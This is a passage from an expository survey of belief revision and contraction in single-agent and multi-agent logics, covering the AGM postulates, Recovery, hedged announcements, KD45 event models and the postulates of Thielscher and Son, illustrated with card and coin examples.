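- **∗4.** If two agents have ruled out the same worlds and both learn φ and then ¬φ, they end up with identical numbers, however much they disagreed before. If Ann learns "not red" and then "red", she forgets that she found white more plausible than blue.
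- **∗5.** Information that supports φ can weaken the agent's conviction that φ. If the only φ-world is at 0 and the only ¬φ-world at 2, learning φ brings the ¬φ-world down to 1.

The three faults show that the AGM postulates are too weak for this setting, and Camargo leaves stronger ones to later work. But the Darwiche–Pearl postulates already exclude all three methods. By DP2, if Ann learns "not red" and then "red", she should have the same beliefs as if she had learned only "red", but under ∗2 she can no longer learn "red". Method ∗4 makes all ¬φ-worlds equally plausible, but DP2 requires their order to stay the same. Method ∗5 violates DP3. Suppose Ann starts with her original numbers and learns that the card is not blue. The blue world moves down from 2 to 1, level with white. If she then learns that the card is not red, she thinks that it may be blue, although she would have ruled blue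 out had she not first learned that the card was not blue.

Only ∗0 has none of these faults, and Camargo concludes that it best captures the intention behind AGM revision. This conclusion is convincing as a comparison of the six methods, but less so as a general claim. The argument relies on the idea that agents should change no more than they must, but conservative change, which Camargo does not test, alters less of the ranking and satisfies the same four postulates.

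∗0 also makes little use of its numbers. After Ann learns "not red", red ends up at 2, one step behind blue, so she believes "not red" to degree 1. Now suppose that the card could also have been green, which she thought absurd and numbered 9. The same report from Bob then puts red at 9, and she believes "not red" to degree 8. The strength of this belief depends on the least plausible world compatible with the report, and not at all on how much she trusts Bob.

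## How can an agent give up a belief without adopting its opposite?

In the examples so far, Ann gave up a belief because she learned something incompatible with it. But an agent can also lose her reason for a belief without gaining a reason to believe the opposite. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) gives the example of a prosecutor who believes that a defendant is guilty because he confessed, and then discovers that the confession was extorted. She has not learned that he is innocent, so she should have no view on his guilt. Ann is in the same position if she learns that the friend who told her the card is red was only guessing. In AGM theory this change is called *contraction*, and S ÷ φ is the belief set that remains after an agent with belief set S gives up φ.

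### The contraction postulates

Contraction has its own eight postulates. As in the earlier treatment of AGM, it is a logical truth here that the card has exactly one of the three colours, so "red" is equivalent to ¬white ∧ ¬blue.

| Postulate | Formula | In words | When Ann gives up red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | S ÷ φ = Cn(S ÷ φ) | The agent believes whatever follows from its remaining beliefs | If she keeps ¬blue, she believes red ∨ white |
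| Inclusion | S ÷ φ ⊆ S | The agent gains no beliefs | She does not come to believe white |
| Vacuity | If φ ∉ S, then S ÷ φ = S | Giving up something it did not believe changes nothing | Does not apply, since she believed red |
| Success | If φ is not a logical truth, then φ ∉ S ÷ φ | The agent no longer believes φ | She no longer believes red |
| Recovery | S ⊆ (S ÷ φ) + φ | Adding φ again restores all the old beliefs | If she adds red again, she believes everything she did before |
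| Extensionality | If φ and ψ are equivalent, then S ÷ φ = S ÷ ψ | The wording makes no difference | Giving up ¬white ∧ ¬blue has the same effect |
| Conjunctive overlap | (S ÷ φ) ∩ (S ÷ ψ) ⊆ S ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) | A belief that survives giving up φ, and also survives giving up ψ, survives giving up φ ∧ ψ | She keeps what she would keep both on giving up ¬white and on giving up ¬blue |
| Conjunctive inclusion | If φ ∉ S ÷ (φ ∧ ψ), then S ÷ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ S ÷ φ | If giving up φ ∧ ψ costs the agent φ, it costs everything that giving up φ alone would | If she loses ¬white, she keeps nothing that she would lose on giving up ¬white alone |

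Ann cannot give up "red" alone. Her beliefs ¬white and ¬blue together entail it, so she must also give up at least one of them. She can end up undecided between red and white, between red and blue, or among all three.

Alchourrón and colleagues obtained these results by partial meet contraction. This method takes the largest subsets of S that do not entail φ, selects some of them, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. Ann has two such subsets, one with ¬blue and one with ¬white, and selecting both leaves her undecided among the three colours.

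The selection can be based on a ranking of worlds by plausibility. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) defines contraction with Grove's spheres so that, after contraction by φ, the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs are the old ones together with the most plausible ¬φ-worlds. Ann ranks r first, w second and b third, so w joins r. She now thinks the card is red or white, and she still believes it is not blue. Grove proved that the operations defined this way are exactly those that satisfy all eight postulates.

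Bonanno turns this into a test for each belief. A belief ψ survives contraction by φ if the agent believes ψ and would also believe it given ¬φ. In the notation of conditional belief, the test is Bψ ∧ B^¬φ ψ. When Ann gives up the belief "red", "¬blue" passes both parts of the test, "red" fails the second part, and "white" fails the first.

### The Levi and Harper identities

Contraction and revision are interdefinable:

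- **Levi identity:** S ∗ φ = (S ÷ ¬φ) + φ. To revise by φ, give up ¬φ and then add φ.
- **Harper identity:** S ÷ φ = (S ∗ ¬φ) ∩ S. To give up φ, keep the old beliefs that would survive revision by ¬φ.

Suppose Ann learns that the card is not red. By the Levi identity, she first gives up red, which leaves the worlds r and w. Adding ¬red then removes r, so she believes that the card is white, as she did after direct revision. By the Harper identity, contraction by red keeps the sentences that are in both S and S ∗ ¬red. S contains the sentences true at r, and S ∗ ¬red contains those true at w, so she keeps the sentences true at both worlds. This matches the earlier result of contraction by red.

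The Levi identity also shows why an agent giving up a belief should not always keep as many of its other beliefs as logic allows. Suppose Ann has no view on whether it is raining, and giving up her belief that the card is red lets in only one new world, where the card is white and it is raining. If she then learns that the card is not red, only that world remains, so a report about the card leads her to believe that it is raining. Contraction by a ranking avoids this by letting in tied worlds together.

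Garapa and colleagues use contraction to model how an agent reacts to weak sources. If information is highly credible, the agent revises its beliefs to include it. If it is less credible, the agent stops believing its negation without accepting the information itself. If it is not credible at all, the agent's beliefs stay the same. A moderately reliable informant who says "not red" would leave Ann undecided between red and white.

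### The dispute over Recovery

Recovery often gives the right result. Someone who believes that she has a dollar in her pocket, comes to doubt it, and then finds the dollar regains her original beliefs. But Recovery is the most disputed postulate in the theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. She then learns from a reliable source that Cleopatra had a child. Recovery requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, though she has no evidence for this.

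In the four possible worlds, Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, only a son, only a daughter, or neither. The reader at first considers only the first world possible, and giving up "Cleopatra had a child" adds the last. The reader therefore still believes that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only reason to believe this. Learning that Cleopatra did have a child then rules out the last world and leaves only the first. In general, Recovery requires contraction by φ to add only worlds where φ is false.

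One defence of Recovery is that it follows from *core-retainment*, a principle that looks much weaker. Core-retainment allows an agent who gives up φ to lose a belief ψ only if ψ helps to entail φ, that is, only if some belief set T contained in S lacks φ while T + ψ contains it.

1. Since ψ is in S, so is φ → ψ. Suppose that the agent loses φ → ψ on giving up φ.
2. By core-retainment, some belief set T contained in S lacks φ, but T + (φ → ψ) contains it.
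3. So T contains (φ → ψ) → φ. This formula is logically equivalent to φ, so T contains φ after all, which is a contradiction.
4. The agent therefore keeps φ → ψ, and gets ψ back on adding φ again.

Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, take this as a reason to trust Recovery. But the Cleopatra case is an equally strong objection to core-retainment. "If she had a child, she had both" does not help to entail that she had a child, yet the reader should still give it up because its source turned out to be fiction.

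Chopra and colleagues also reply to the Cleopatra example. They argue that if the same source first gives the reader reason to doubt that Cleopatra had a child and then takes it back, the reader's original beliefs should return, but they need not return if the second report comes from someone else. This explains why the dollar and Cleopatra examples differ, but what matters seems to be whether the reason for doubt has gone. If the friend adds, "She did have a child, but the book is still a novel", the source is the same, but the reader should not regain her beliefs about the son and daughter. AGM theory cannot make either distinction because S ÷ φ depends only on S and φ.

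Bonanno replies by reinterpreting contraction. If S ÷ φ contains what the agent believes both now and on the supposition that φ is false, then dropping the supposition naturally brings the agent back to S. He allows that Recovery may be doubtful as a principle about actual changes of belief, and the reader of the novel has actually changed her mind.

The best-known contraction without Recovery is *severe withdrawal*, studied by Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco. A belief survives the loss of φ only if it is more *entrenched* than φ, meaning that we must go further down the ranking to find a world where it is false than to find one where φ is false. If the reader ranks the other three worlds equally, giving up "Cleopatra had a child" leaves all four open, and when she later learns that there was a child, she believes only that. The drawback is that two unrelated beliefs cannot each survive the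 loss of the other, since each would have to be more entrenched than the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. Giving up at least one of these beliefs forces her to give up the other. The encyclopedia still lists finding a plausible contraction of belief sets without Recovery as an open problem.

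Dropping Recovery would not change how agents revise, because under the Levi identity, adding ¬φ removes any extra φ-worlds let in by giving up φ. But repeated revision has a problem like the one in the Cleopatra example. Suppose the reader learns that Cleopatra had no child, and then that she had one. The postulate DP2 requires the reader to end up with the beliefs she would have had on hearing only the second report. She already believed that report when she trusted the book, so hearing it alone would have changed nothing. She therefore believes again that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. Chopra and colleagues reject DP2 as too strong and propose weaker principles modelled on Recovery.

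### Keeping a record of reasons

Before AGM, programmers had already dealt with lost support by recording the justifications for each belief. In the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979, these are typically other beliefs, and the program holds a belief only while at least one of its justifications remains valid. When the program retracts a belief, it therefore also retracts any others that depended on that one alone.

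Suppose Ann believes that the card is red only because her friend said so, and believes that it is not blue only because it is red. She then learns that her friend was guessing. AGM contraction with her ranking leaves her believing "not blue". A truth maintenance system drops "red" because its only justification is gone, and then drops "not blue" for the same reason. This seems the better result, since Ann has no remaining evidence against blue. If she had also glimpsed the card and seen that it was not blue, the system would have a second justification for "not blue" and would keep it.

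AGM theory can match the first result if Ann ranks white and blue equally, so a defender can say that her ranking should have reflected her reasons. This defense doesn't work for the Cleopatra example, because contraction based on any ranking satisfies Recovery. In a truth maintenance system, the beliefs that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter stay out, because the book was their justification.

Belief bases, which Lorini and Rozplokhas used for groups, bring part of this idea into the AGM tradition, because everything an agent believes must follow from the sentences in its base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Their belief sets are identical, but the first holds the two beliefs independently, while the second's basic beliefs are that the party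 will support the subsidy and that Ms Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Because of this difference, when both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, the first still expects Ms Smith to vote for it and the second expects her to vote against it.

### Announcing that something might be false

Contraction needs an event to cause it. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) consider Alice, who believes that she locked her office door. Bob tells her that it might be open, and she suspends judgment. Belardinelli and Zhang call Bob's statement a *hedged public announcement*.

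Dynamic epistemic logic in its original form cannot represent an agent giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. Its event models have arrows between events instead of a ranking. After an event, an agent's belief relation leads from one world-event pair to another only if it led from the first world to the second before. So no event can make an agent consider a world possible that its beliefs had excluded. If the door is closed at every world that Alice considers possible, this is still true after any event. She may gain beliefs, even contradictory ones, but she never loses a belief about the facts.

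Ranked models keep the excluded worlds in reserve, but Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no event model with the priority rule can take Alice from her first state to her second. For Ann, with her strict ranking r, w, b, the reason is short:

1. Suppose that after some event she thinks the card may be red and may be white. Then a pair containing r and a pair containing w are both among the best, so they tie.
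2. Under the priority rule, two pairs tie only if their events tie and their worlds tie.
3. But Ann ranked r strictly above w.

Whatever the event, she therefore ends up convinced of a single colour.

This is a problem for the priority rule more than for rankings. Alice's final state is a ranked model with the two worlds tied, and AGM contraction reaches it by giving the best "open" worlds the same rank as the best worlds overall. Camargo's method ∗1 also left Ann undecided in this way.

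Belardinelli and Zhang also object that ranked models make everyone introspective. They describe an employer who professes belief in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. He may believe that candidates of that gender are more qualified while believing that he doesn't believe this. Only those who accept such cases need a model without introspection.

### What the hedged announcement adds

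Their own operation works on ordinary Kripke models, with no conditions on the belief relation. When someone announces that φ might be false, each agent that believes φ starts to consider *every* ¬φ-world possible. Agents that already thought φ might be false do not change, since adding more ¬φ-worlds would make them lose beliefs for no reason.

The formula [÷φ]ψ means that ψ is true after this change. If ψ is objective, an agent believes it afterwards exactly when:

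- it believed ψ before, and
- if it believed φ, ψ is true at all ¬φ-worlds.

AGM contraction by a ranking differs only in checking the *best* ¬φ-worlds. When Ann hears that the card might not be red, AGM contraction adds only w, but Belardinelli and Zhang's operation adds both w and b, so she also stops believing that the card is not blue.

They give an example where this loss is clearly excessive. Alice also believes that there is a department meeting in the afternoon, and Bob's remark about the door should not affect that belief. But the worlds where the door is open include some without a meeting, so she loses both beliefs. For Alice alone, we could use a more specific announcement, that the door might be open *and* the meeting on. But Clark, who is with her, does not know what she believes about the meeting. He should expect her to keep her view whatever it is, and Belardinelli and Zhang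 prove that no single formula has that effect.

They therefore also define event models with a second kind of arrow, which leads to events that the agent newly considers possible, whatever it believed before. One such arrow leads from "closed, with a meeting" to "open, with a meeting", and another connects the two events without a meeting. This solves the problem, but whoever builds the model has to decide which worlds each agent should reconsider, whereas in AGM theory the ranking determines this.

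### Which AGM properties hold

| Property | Status for hedged announcements |
|---|---|
| Closure, Extensionality | Hold for all formulas |
| Success | Holds for every objective φ that is false somewhere in the model, but not for every φ |
| Inclusion | Agents gain no objective beliefs, but can gain beliefs about beliefs |
| Conjunctive overlap | Holds for the agent's objective beliefs |
| Conjunctive inclusion | Holds for objective beliefs if the conjunct that the agent gives up is also objective |
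| Vacuity | Holds if no agent believes φ at any world |
| Recovery | Fails in general |

The announcement also never makes consistent beliefs inconsistent, because it only adds arrows. Most of the failures arise because the announcement changes facts about belief. After Ann stops believing red, she believes that she does not believe it. This new belief violates Inclusion. Bob has seen a blue card, so he does not believe red and keeps his arrows. But he no longer believes that Ann is convinced it is red, which violates Vacuity.

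The failure of Recovery is less of an advantage than it sounds. Announcing φ afterwards need not restore the whole original model, but an agent who believed an objective φ does regain its objective beliefs, because the operation added only ¬φ-worlds. The reader who hears that Cleopatra might have had no child, and then that she had one, again believes that she had a son and a daughter.

Success fails for some Moore-type sentences. Suppose Bob tells Ann, "The card might be blue while you believe that it is not." This should make her stop believing that blue ∧ B_Ann ¬blue is false. The formula is true only at b, so she starts to consider b possible. She then no longer believes ¬blue, which makes the formula false everywhere, so she still believes that it is false. "The card might be blue without your believing it" succeeds, since at b she still does not believe blue. That second sentence was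 the one that caused trouble for ordinary announcements. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that contraction by φ succeeds whenever φ is equivalent to a formula built from atoms and negated atoms with "and", "or" and the belief operators, but they do not have a complete description of the successful formulas.

Their logic has a complete set of axioms. Write ∀φ for "φ is true at every world of the model". The main axiom is:

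- [÷φ]B_a ψ ↔ (B_a [÷φ]ψ ∧ (B_a φ → ∀(¬φ → [÷φ]ψ)))

This is the test for objective ψ given above, with [÷φ]ψ in place of ψ because the announcement can change the truth of formulas about belief. With this law and simpler ones for the other connectives, we can rewrite any formula with hedged announcements as one without them. Completeness then follows from the known completeness of the logic of belief with ∀. Belardinelli and Zhang also give complete axioms for their extended event models.

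### What knowledge protects

Belardinelli and Zhang's models contain belief but not knowledge, and combining the two requires a change. Suppose the card is red, Bob has seen it, and someone says it might not be red. The operation adds w and b to the worlds Bob considers possible, so he stops believing something he knows, which violates the entailment property. He also loses introspection. His arrows from w still lead only to w, so he now considers it possible that he believes the card is white, although he does not. Belardinelli and Zhang acknowledge this loss of introspection in their general framework and leave open which event models avoid it.

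We can avoid both problems by letting each agent add only worlds from its own cell. An agent in a Kraus and Lehmann model has the same beliefs throughout a cell, so contraction adds the same worlds everywhere in the cell, and all four of their conditions still hold. Contraction also can't remove a belief in something the agent knows, because what the agent knows is true at every world in its cell. Bob still believes "red" and Ann still believes "red, white or blue", whatever anyone says.

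Under the conditional test Bψ ∧ B^¬φ ψ, an agent cannot give up a belief that it knows to be true. If the agent knows φ, it believes everything on the supposition ¬φ, so contraction by φ leaves its beliefs unchanged. AGM theory needs a separate device to impose this limit. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls shielded contraction, we specify which beliefs the agent can retract, and trying to remove any other belief has no effect.

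Only knowledge in the S5 sense has this protection. If the card is red, Ann's belief that it is red is safe, so it counts as knowledge in Stalnaker's sense and no true announcement about the colour can remove it. A remark that the card might not be red can still remove it, because it makes w as plausible to her as r without giving her any information about the card.

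## Can many agents' beliefs be revised together and stay consistent?

Most of the belief changes described so far were public or involved only one agent. But people also learn things privately, and then one person's beliefs change while everyone else's beliefs about that person stay the same. This is awkward for Kripke models because Ann's arrows from a world determine both what she believes if that world is actual and what Bob takes her to believe if he considers that world possible.

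In the card model, suppose Ann peeks at the card while Bob is looking away. If we redirect her belief arrow from b so that it leads to b instead of r, she believes that the card is blue. But Bob's arrow from b also leads to b, so he now believes that she believes the card is blue, although he noticed nothing.

We therefore have to copy part of the model by adding a world b′, which has the same facts as b and which we treat as the actual world. Ann's arrow from b′ leads to b′, and Bob's leads to the old world b, where her arrow still leads to r. Ann now believes that the card is blue, and Bob still believes that she believes it is red. She also correctly believes that he believes this. Both relations still satisfy KD45.

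### A coin in a box

Event models with arrows between events make such copies automatically. *Exploring the KD45n Property of a Kripke Model* (Son, Pontelli and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a coin in a closed box. The coin lies heads up, but neither of the two agents, here called Ann and Bob, knows this. Ann looks into the box while Bob isn't paying attention.

The event model has two events, *peek*, which can occur only if the coin lies heads up, and *nothing*, which can occur either way. Ann can tell the two apart, so her arrow from each event leads back to that event. Bob's arrows from both events lead to *nothing*. The new worlds are again pairs of a world and an event, and an agent has an arrow from one pair to another if it has an arrow between their worlds and an arrow between their events.

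| New world | Ann's belief leads to | Bob's belief leads to |
|---|---|---|
| heads, *peek* (actual) | heads, *peek* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* |
| heads, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* |
| tails, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* | heads, *nothing*; tails, *nothing* |

The last two rows are an unchanged copy of the original model, and all of Bob's arrows lead there, so he has no view about the coin and believes that Ann has none either. Son and colleagues treat knowledge as true belief, so Ann knows that the coin lies heads up and knows that Bob wrongly believes she doesn't.

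### When an update breaks one agent's beliefs

Suppose Ann believes the coin lies heads up, Bob believes it lies tails up, and someone truthfully announces "heads" to both. The update deletes the tails world and with it Bob's only belief arrow, so he then believes every formula, as in the single-agent case. Ann's beliefs remain consistent.

The model as a whole also remains consistent, since no formula can be both true and false at the actual world. The formula "Bob believes a contradiction" is true there, and Ann believes it because her only arrow leads to the one remaining world. In a model with several agents, we therefore have to require separately that each agent's beliefs be consistent.

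Son and colleagues looked for conditions under which updates preserve KD45 for everyone. As with announcements, seriality is the difficult part. It carries over under two conditions:

- The Kripke model must be *semi-reflexive*. From every world, each agent must have an arrow to some world with the same facts.
- The event model must be *primitive*. Its relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean, and its preconditions are objective. If an agent has an arrow from one event to another, then either it also has an arrow from the first event to itself, or the other event can occur anywhere and neither event changes any facts.

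The proof for events that change no facts starts with a new world (x, e), made up of an old world x and an event e. Bob has an arrow from x to some world y with the same facts. If he has an arrow from e to itself, then e could also have occurred at y, because its precondition is objective, so he has an arrow to (y, e). If not, he has an arrow from e to some event f that can occur anywhere, so he has an arrow to (y, f). Either way, his arrow leads to a world with the same facts as (x, e). The new model is therefore semi-reflexive too, and the same argument applies to the next update.

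Public announcements of objective formulas are primitive, and so are private ones that other agents do not notice. Many standard puzzles start from S5 models, which are semi-reflexive, so the result covers long sequences of events in those puzzles. But in a semi-reflexive model nobody has a false belief about the facts, since every agent considers possible some world where the facts are as they really are. Agents can be wrong only about one another, as Bob was about Ann. So the result, like the earlier restriction on announcements, leaves out every case where someone must revise a belief about the facts.

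### Planning with false beliefs

Much of this work comes from epistemic planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that gives agents the desired knowledge or beliefs. For example, the goal may be to pass a message to one agent without another noticing. According to *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (Fabiano, 2019), no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists if actions can change the facts and have preconditions about knowledge or belief. Planners therefore usually restrict the problem, for instance by limiting how deeply beliefs can be nested.

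A planner that represents only belief has no other possible worlds to turn to when an observation contradicts an agent's beliefs. Buckingham, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2020), in *Simultaneous Representation of Knowledge and Belief for Epistemic Planning with Belief Revision*, therefore give each agent two relations, one for knowledge and one for belief, as Kraus and Lehmann did. Every action preserves S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, revision brings in new possible worlds.

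Ann's private peek at the card shows why the knowledge and belief relations need separate treatment. Before the peek, Bob knew that Ann believed the card was red. Afterwards Ann no longer believes this, so Bob cannot know that she does, although he has noticed no change. We can represent this by putting b and b′ in one cell of Bob's knowledge relation while his belief arrows from both lead only to b. Bob then keeps his belief about Ann but loses the knowledge, and all of Kraus and Lehmann's conditions still hold if Ann's peek gives her a new cell that contains only b′.

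*Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) illustrates the difference between knowledge and belief with a logic in which agents know the facts they currently observe. One test case is the Sally-Anne task from psychology, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. While Sally is away, she no longer knows where the marble is, but she still believes it is in the basket. The logic also covers false beliefs about other agents' beliefs, and planning in it is no harder than classical planning, which ignores what agents know and believe.

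### Private revision from one agent's point of view

None of these results determines which new beliefs an agent should adopt. AGM theory constrains the choice for one agent, and *Internal Models and Private Multi-agent Belief Revision* (Aucher, 2008) extends it to an agent who has beliefs about others and receives information privately. Aucher models the situation as this agent sees it. Each possibility she considers specifies the facts and everything the other agents believe, including what they believe about her.

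A *multi-agent possible world* is a finite KD45 model with a designated world w, where Ann's only arrow from w leads back to w and no other agent's arrows lead to w. The second condition separates what Bob thinks Ann believes from what she actually believes, as the copy b′ did. An *internal model* is a finite collection of the multi-agent possible worlds that Ann considers possible.

The information she receives may concern the facts or other agents' beliefs, such as "Bob believes that the card is white", but not her own present beliefs, because an introspective agent already knows what they are.

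Aucher proved that the AGM postulates again correspond exactly to revision by a plausibility ranking, which now ranks multi-agent possible worlds. The single-agent proof compared two worlds by revising with a sentence true only at those two. Such sentences still exist for multi-agent worlds, even when two worlds differ only in some deeply nested belief, so the same proof works. They exist because a formula with common-belief operators can describe any finite model completely, apart from differences that no formula can express. However, beliefs can be nested without limit, so there are infinitely many multi-agent worlds even if there are only a few facts. A ranking therefore no longer automatically gives every consistent formula at least one most plausible world, and must meet this as an extra condition.

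Aucher then adds a postulate for private information. If Ann believes ψ and learns φ, she should still believe ψ, provided that φ and ψ concern different subjects. The facts are one subject, and each other agent's beliefs are a separate subject. For example, if Ann believes that it is raining and that Bob believes this too, and a third person tells her privately that it is not raining, she should still believe that Bob believes it is. Aucher argues that a private message leaves the other agents' beliefs unchanged, and that Ann knows this.

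This postulate is too strong. Ann is convinced that the card is red and that Bob has seen it, so she believes that Bob believes it is red. If she learns privately that it is not red, she should conclude that he believed it was another colour, because the message can be evidence about Bob's beliefs even though it does not change them. But the postulate requires her to keep believing that Bob believes the card is red, and so to conclude that he misread it, because "the card is not red" concerns only the facts and "Bob believes that it is red" concerns only Bob.

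Aucher also considers the converse, that any ψ compatible with Ann's beliefs should remain compatible with them when she learns something on a different subject. He rejects it for revision. Suppose Ann believes that Bob or Cath expects rain, and then learns that Bob does not. Vacuity requires her to conclude that Cath does, but the converse principle requires her to leave open that Cath does not. Aucher considers the principle more suitable for update, where the world has changed.

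### Revising a shared model

An internal model suits an agent that must act on its own view of the others. A planner that coordinates several agents keeps one model of the actual situation and everyone's beliefs, and changes it with each action. Thielscher and Son asked what the AGM postulates should require in this case. Their revisions have the form "agent a comes to believe φ", where φ is objective, and the result must again be a single Kripke model with an actual world.

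Let S be the set of all formulas true at the actual world. Unlike an AGM belief set, S must contain either φ or ¬φ for every formula φ. One such set can be a subset of another only if the two are identical, so a postulate like Inclusion would hardly ever hold. Thielscher and Son therefore compare only *first-degree beliefs*, the agents' beliefs in objective formulas. They write S ⊆ S′ if every first-degree belief in S is also in S′.

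This comparison ignores agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose that a coin lies heads up, Bob is convinced that it lies tails up, and Ann has no view. In one model, Ann believes that Bob believes "tails". In another, she thinks that he may believe "heads". The first-degree beliefs are the same in both models, so each set counts as a subset of the other.

Expansion, written S + B_a φ, now has to produce a new model. If Ann is the agent, the construction is as follows:

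1. Keep the old model intact.
2. Add a replica of it, and delete from the replica all of Ann's arrows that lead to worlds where φ is false.
3. Add a new actual world with the same facts as the old one. The other agents' arrows lead from it into the old model, as they did before. Ann's arrows lead to the replicas of those worlds she considered possible where φ is true.

If Ann comes to believe "heads" in the first coin model, Bob's beliefs don't change, including his belief that she has no view. Ann still believes that he believes "tails". If she had instead become convinced of "tails", she would have no arrow leaving the new actual world, so she would believe everything, as in AGM expansion, but only her beliefs would become contradictory.

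Bob's arrows inside the replica lead to other worlds of the replica, where Ann already believes "heads". As an unwanted result, Ann comes to believe that Bob believes that she believes "heads", although he has noticed nothing and she had no reason to think he had. Pointing Bob's arrows from the replica back to the old model would avoid this. The postulates do not rule out the unwanted belief because they compare only first-degree beliefs.

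### The generalised postulates

Closure holds automatically, because the formulas true at a world include all their consequences. The others are as follows.

| Postulate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | B_a φ ∈ S ∗ B_a φ | The agent believes the new information |
| Inclusion | S ∗ B_a φ ⊆ S + B_a φ | Nobody gains a first-degree belief that expansion would not give them |
| Vacuity | If B_a ¬φ ∉ S, then S + B_a φ ⊆ S ∗ B_a φ | If the agent did not believe ¬φ, everyone has at least the first-degree beliefs that expansion gives them |
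| Consistency 1 | If φ is consistent, B_a ⊥ ∉ S ∗ B_a φ | The agent's new beliefs are consistent |
| Consistency 2 | If φ is consistent and B_b ⊥ ∉ S, then B_b ⊥ ∉ S ∗ B_a φ | Nobody else's beliefs become contradictory |
| Extensionality | If B_a φ ↔ B_b ψ is a theorem, S ∗ B_a φ = S ∗ B_b ψ | The wording makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | S ∗ B_a (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (S ∗ B_a φ) + B_a ψ | Learning both together adds nothing beyond revising by φ and then expanding by ψ |
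| Subexpansion | If B_a ¬ψ ∉ S ∗ B_a φ, then (S ∗ B_a φ) + B_a ψ ⊆ S ∗ B_a (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the revised beliefs, expanding by it adds nothing beyond learning both together |

AGM needed only one consistency postulate. The additional one, Consistency 2, excludes what happened to Bob after the announcement of "heads".

The postulates deliberately let Bob's beliefs about Ann change when she learns something, since he may have heard the news too. But they also do little to preserve his beliefs about the facts. If the news is consistent with Ann's beliefs, Vacuity preserves what he believes. If it contradicts them, Vacuity does not apply, Inclusion only prevents him from gaining beliefs, and Consistency 2 only requires that his beliefs not be contradictory.

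Thielscher and Son's simplest operator is a version of full meet revision. If the news is compatible with Ann's beliefs, the operator expands the model. If not, it discards the model and expands one in which nobody believes anything except logical truths. So when Ann learns that the card is not red, Bob stops believing that it is blue, even though he is looking at it. He also comes to believe, falsely, that Ann has no views about the card. The operator nevertheless satisfies all the generalised AGM postulates.

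### Repeated revision with several agents

The postulates for repeated revision generalise in the same way, except that successive pieces of information may reach different agents. Full meet revision satisfies all of the Darwiche–Pearl postulates except DP2. Suppose Ann believes the card is red, Bob believes it is blue, and Ann learns "not red" and then "red". DP2 requires everyone to have the same first-degree beliefs as if she had learned only "red", which she already believed. But revising by "not red" removes Bob's belief that the card is blue, and revising by "red" does not restore it.

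Full meet revision also violates Independence. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) proves this with two agents. Suppose Ann learns that it is raining, and then Bob learns something that contradicts his beliefs. His revision erases everyone's beliefs, so Ann no longer believes that it is raining. Independence requires her to keep this belief, because Bob's news alone would not have led her to deny it.

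Independence implies both DP3 and DP4 when there is one agent, but only DP4 when there are several. DP3 can fail if Ann's beliefs are initially contradictory and Bob's revision happens to restore her consistency. Independence does not prevent this because it does not apply to Ann, who initially believes ¬φ as well as φ.

### Changing worlds instead of discarding them

Thielscher and Son's second operator avoids mass forgetting by using an event model. Ordinary event models for observation are not enough, because observation reveals only what is true, and an agent can also come to believe something false. The new operator applies to information that is a conjunction of atoms and negated atoms. If Ann did not believe the opposite, she drops the worlds where the information is false. If she did, she changes each world she considered possible just enough to make the information true. The other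 agents' arrows lead to an event in which nothing happens, so their beliefs stay the same.

The second case is update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, not revision, because each world changes separately. Applying it after the first case can violate DP2. Suppose Ann thinks that either Bob is in his office and the light is on, or he is out and the light is off. She learns that he is in and concludes that the light is on. She then learns that he is out. This contradicts her beliefs, so she changes only the fact about Bob and now believes that the light is on in an empty office. If she had learned only that he was out, she would have believed that the light was off. DP2 requires the two results to be the same.

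Thielscher and Son acknowledge that the operator fails DP1 and DP2 in general, and they prove that it satisfies all the AGM postulates. But Subexpansion can also fail. Suppose Ann is also convinced that the office is locked.

- If she learns that it is unlocked, she changes only the lock in both worlds. Expanding by "Bob is in" then leaves one world, where the light is on.
- If she learns "it is unlocked and Bob is in" all at once, she changes both worlds so that Bob is in. The light is on in one of them and off in the other.

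Subexpansion requires her to believe in the second case that the light is on, and she does not.

A third operator always changes worlds, even if the new information fits the agent's beliefs. If the facts are independent and each report concerns one fact, the operator satisfies DP1 and DP2, because the second change overwrites the first. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every postulate, but it violates Vacuity. In the earlier two-card example, Vacuity requires Ann to conclude that the right card is face up. The operator instead turns over the left card in one of her two worlds and leaves the other world alone, so she has no view about the right card.

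| Operator | If the news fits | If the news contradicts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full meet | Drop worlds | Erase everyone's beliefs | Fails DP2 and Independence |
| Mixed event model | Drop worlds | Change each world | Fails DP1, DP2 and Subexpansion |
| Always change worlds | Change each world | Change each world | Fails Vacuity |

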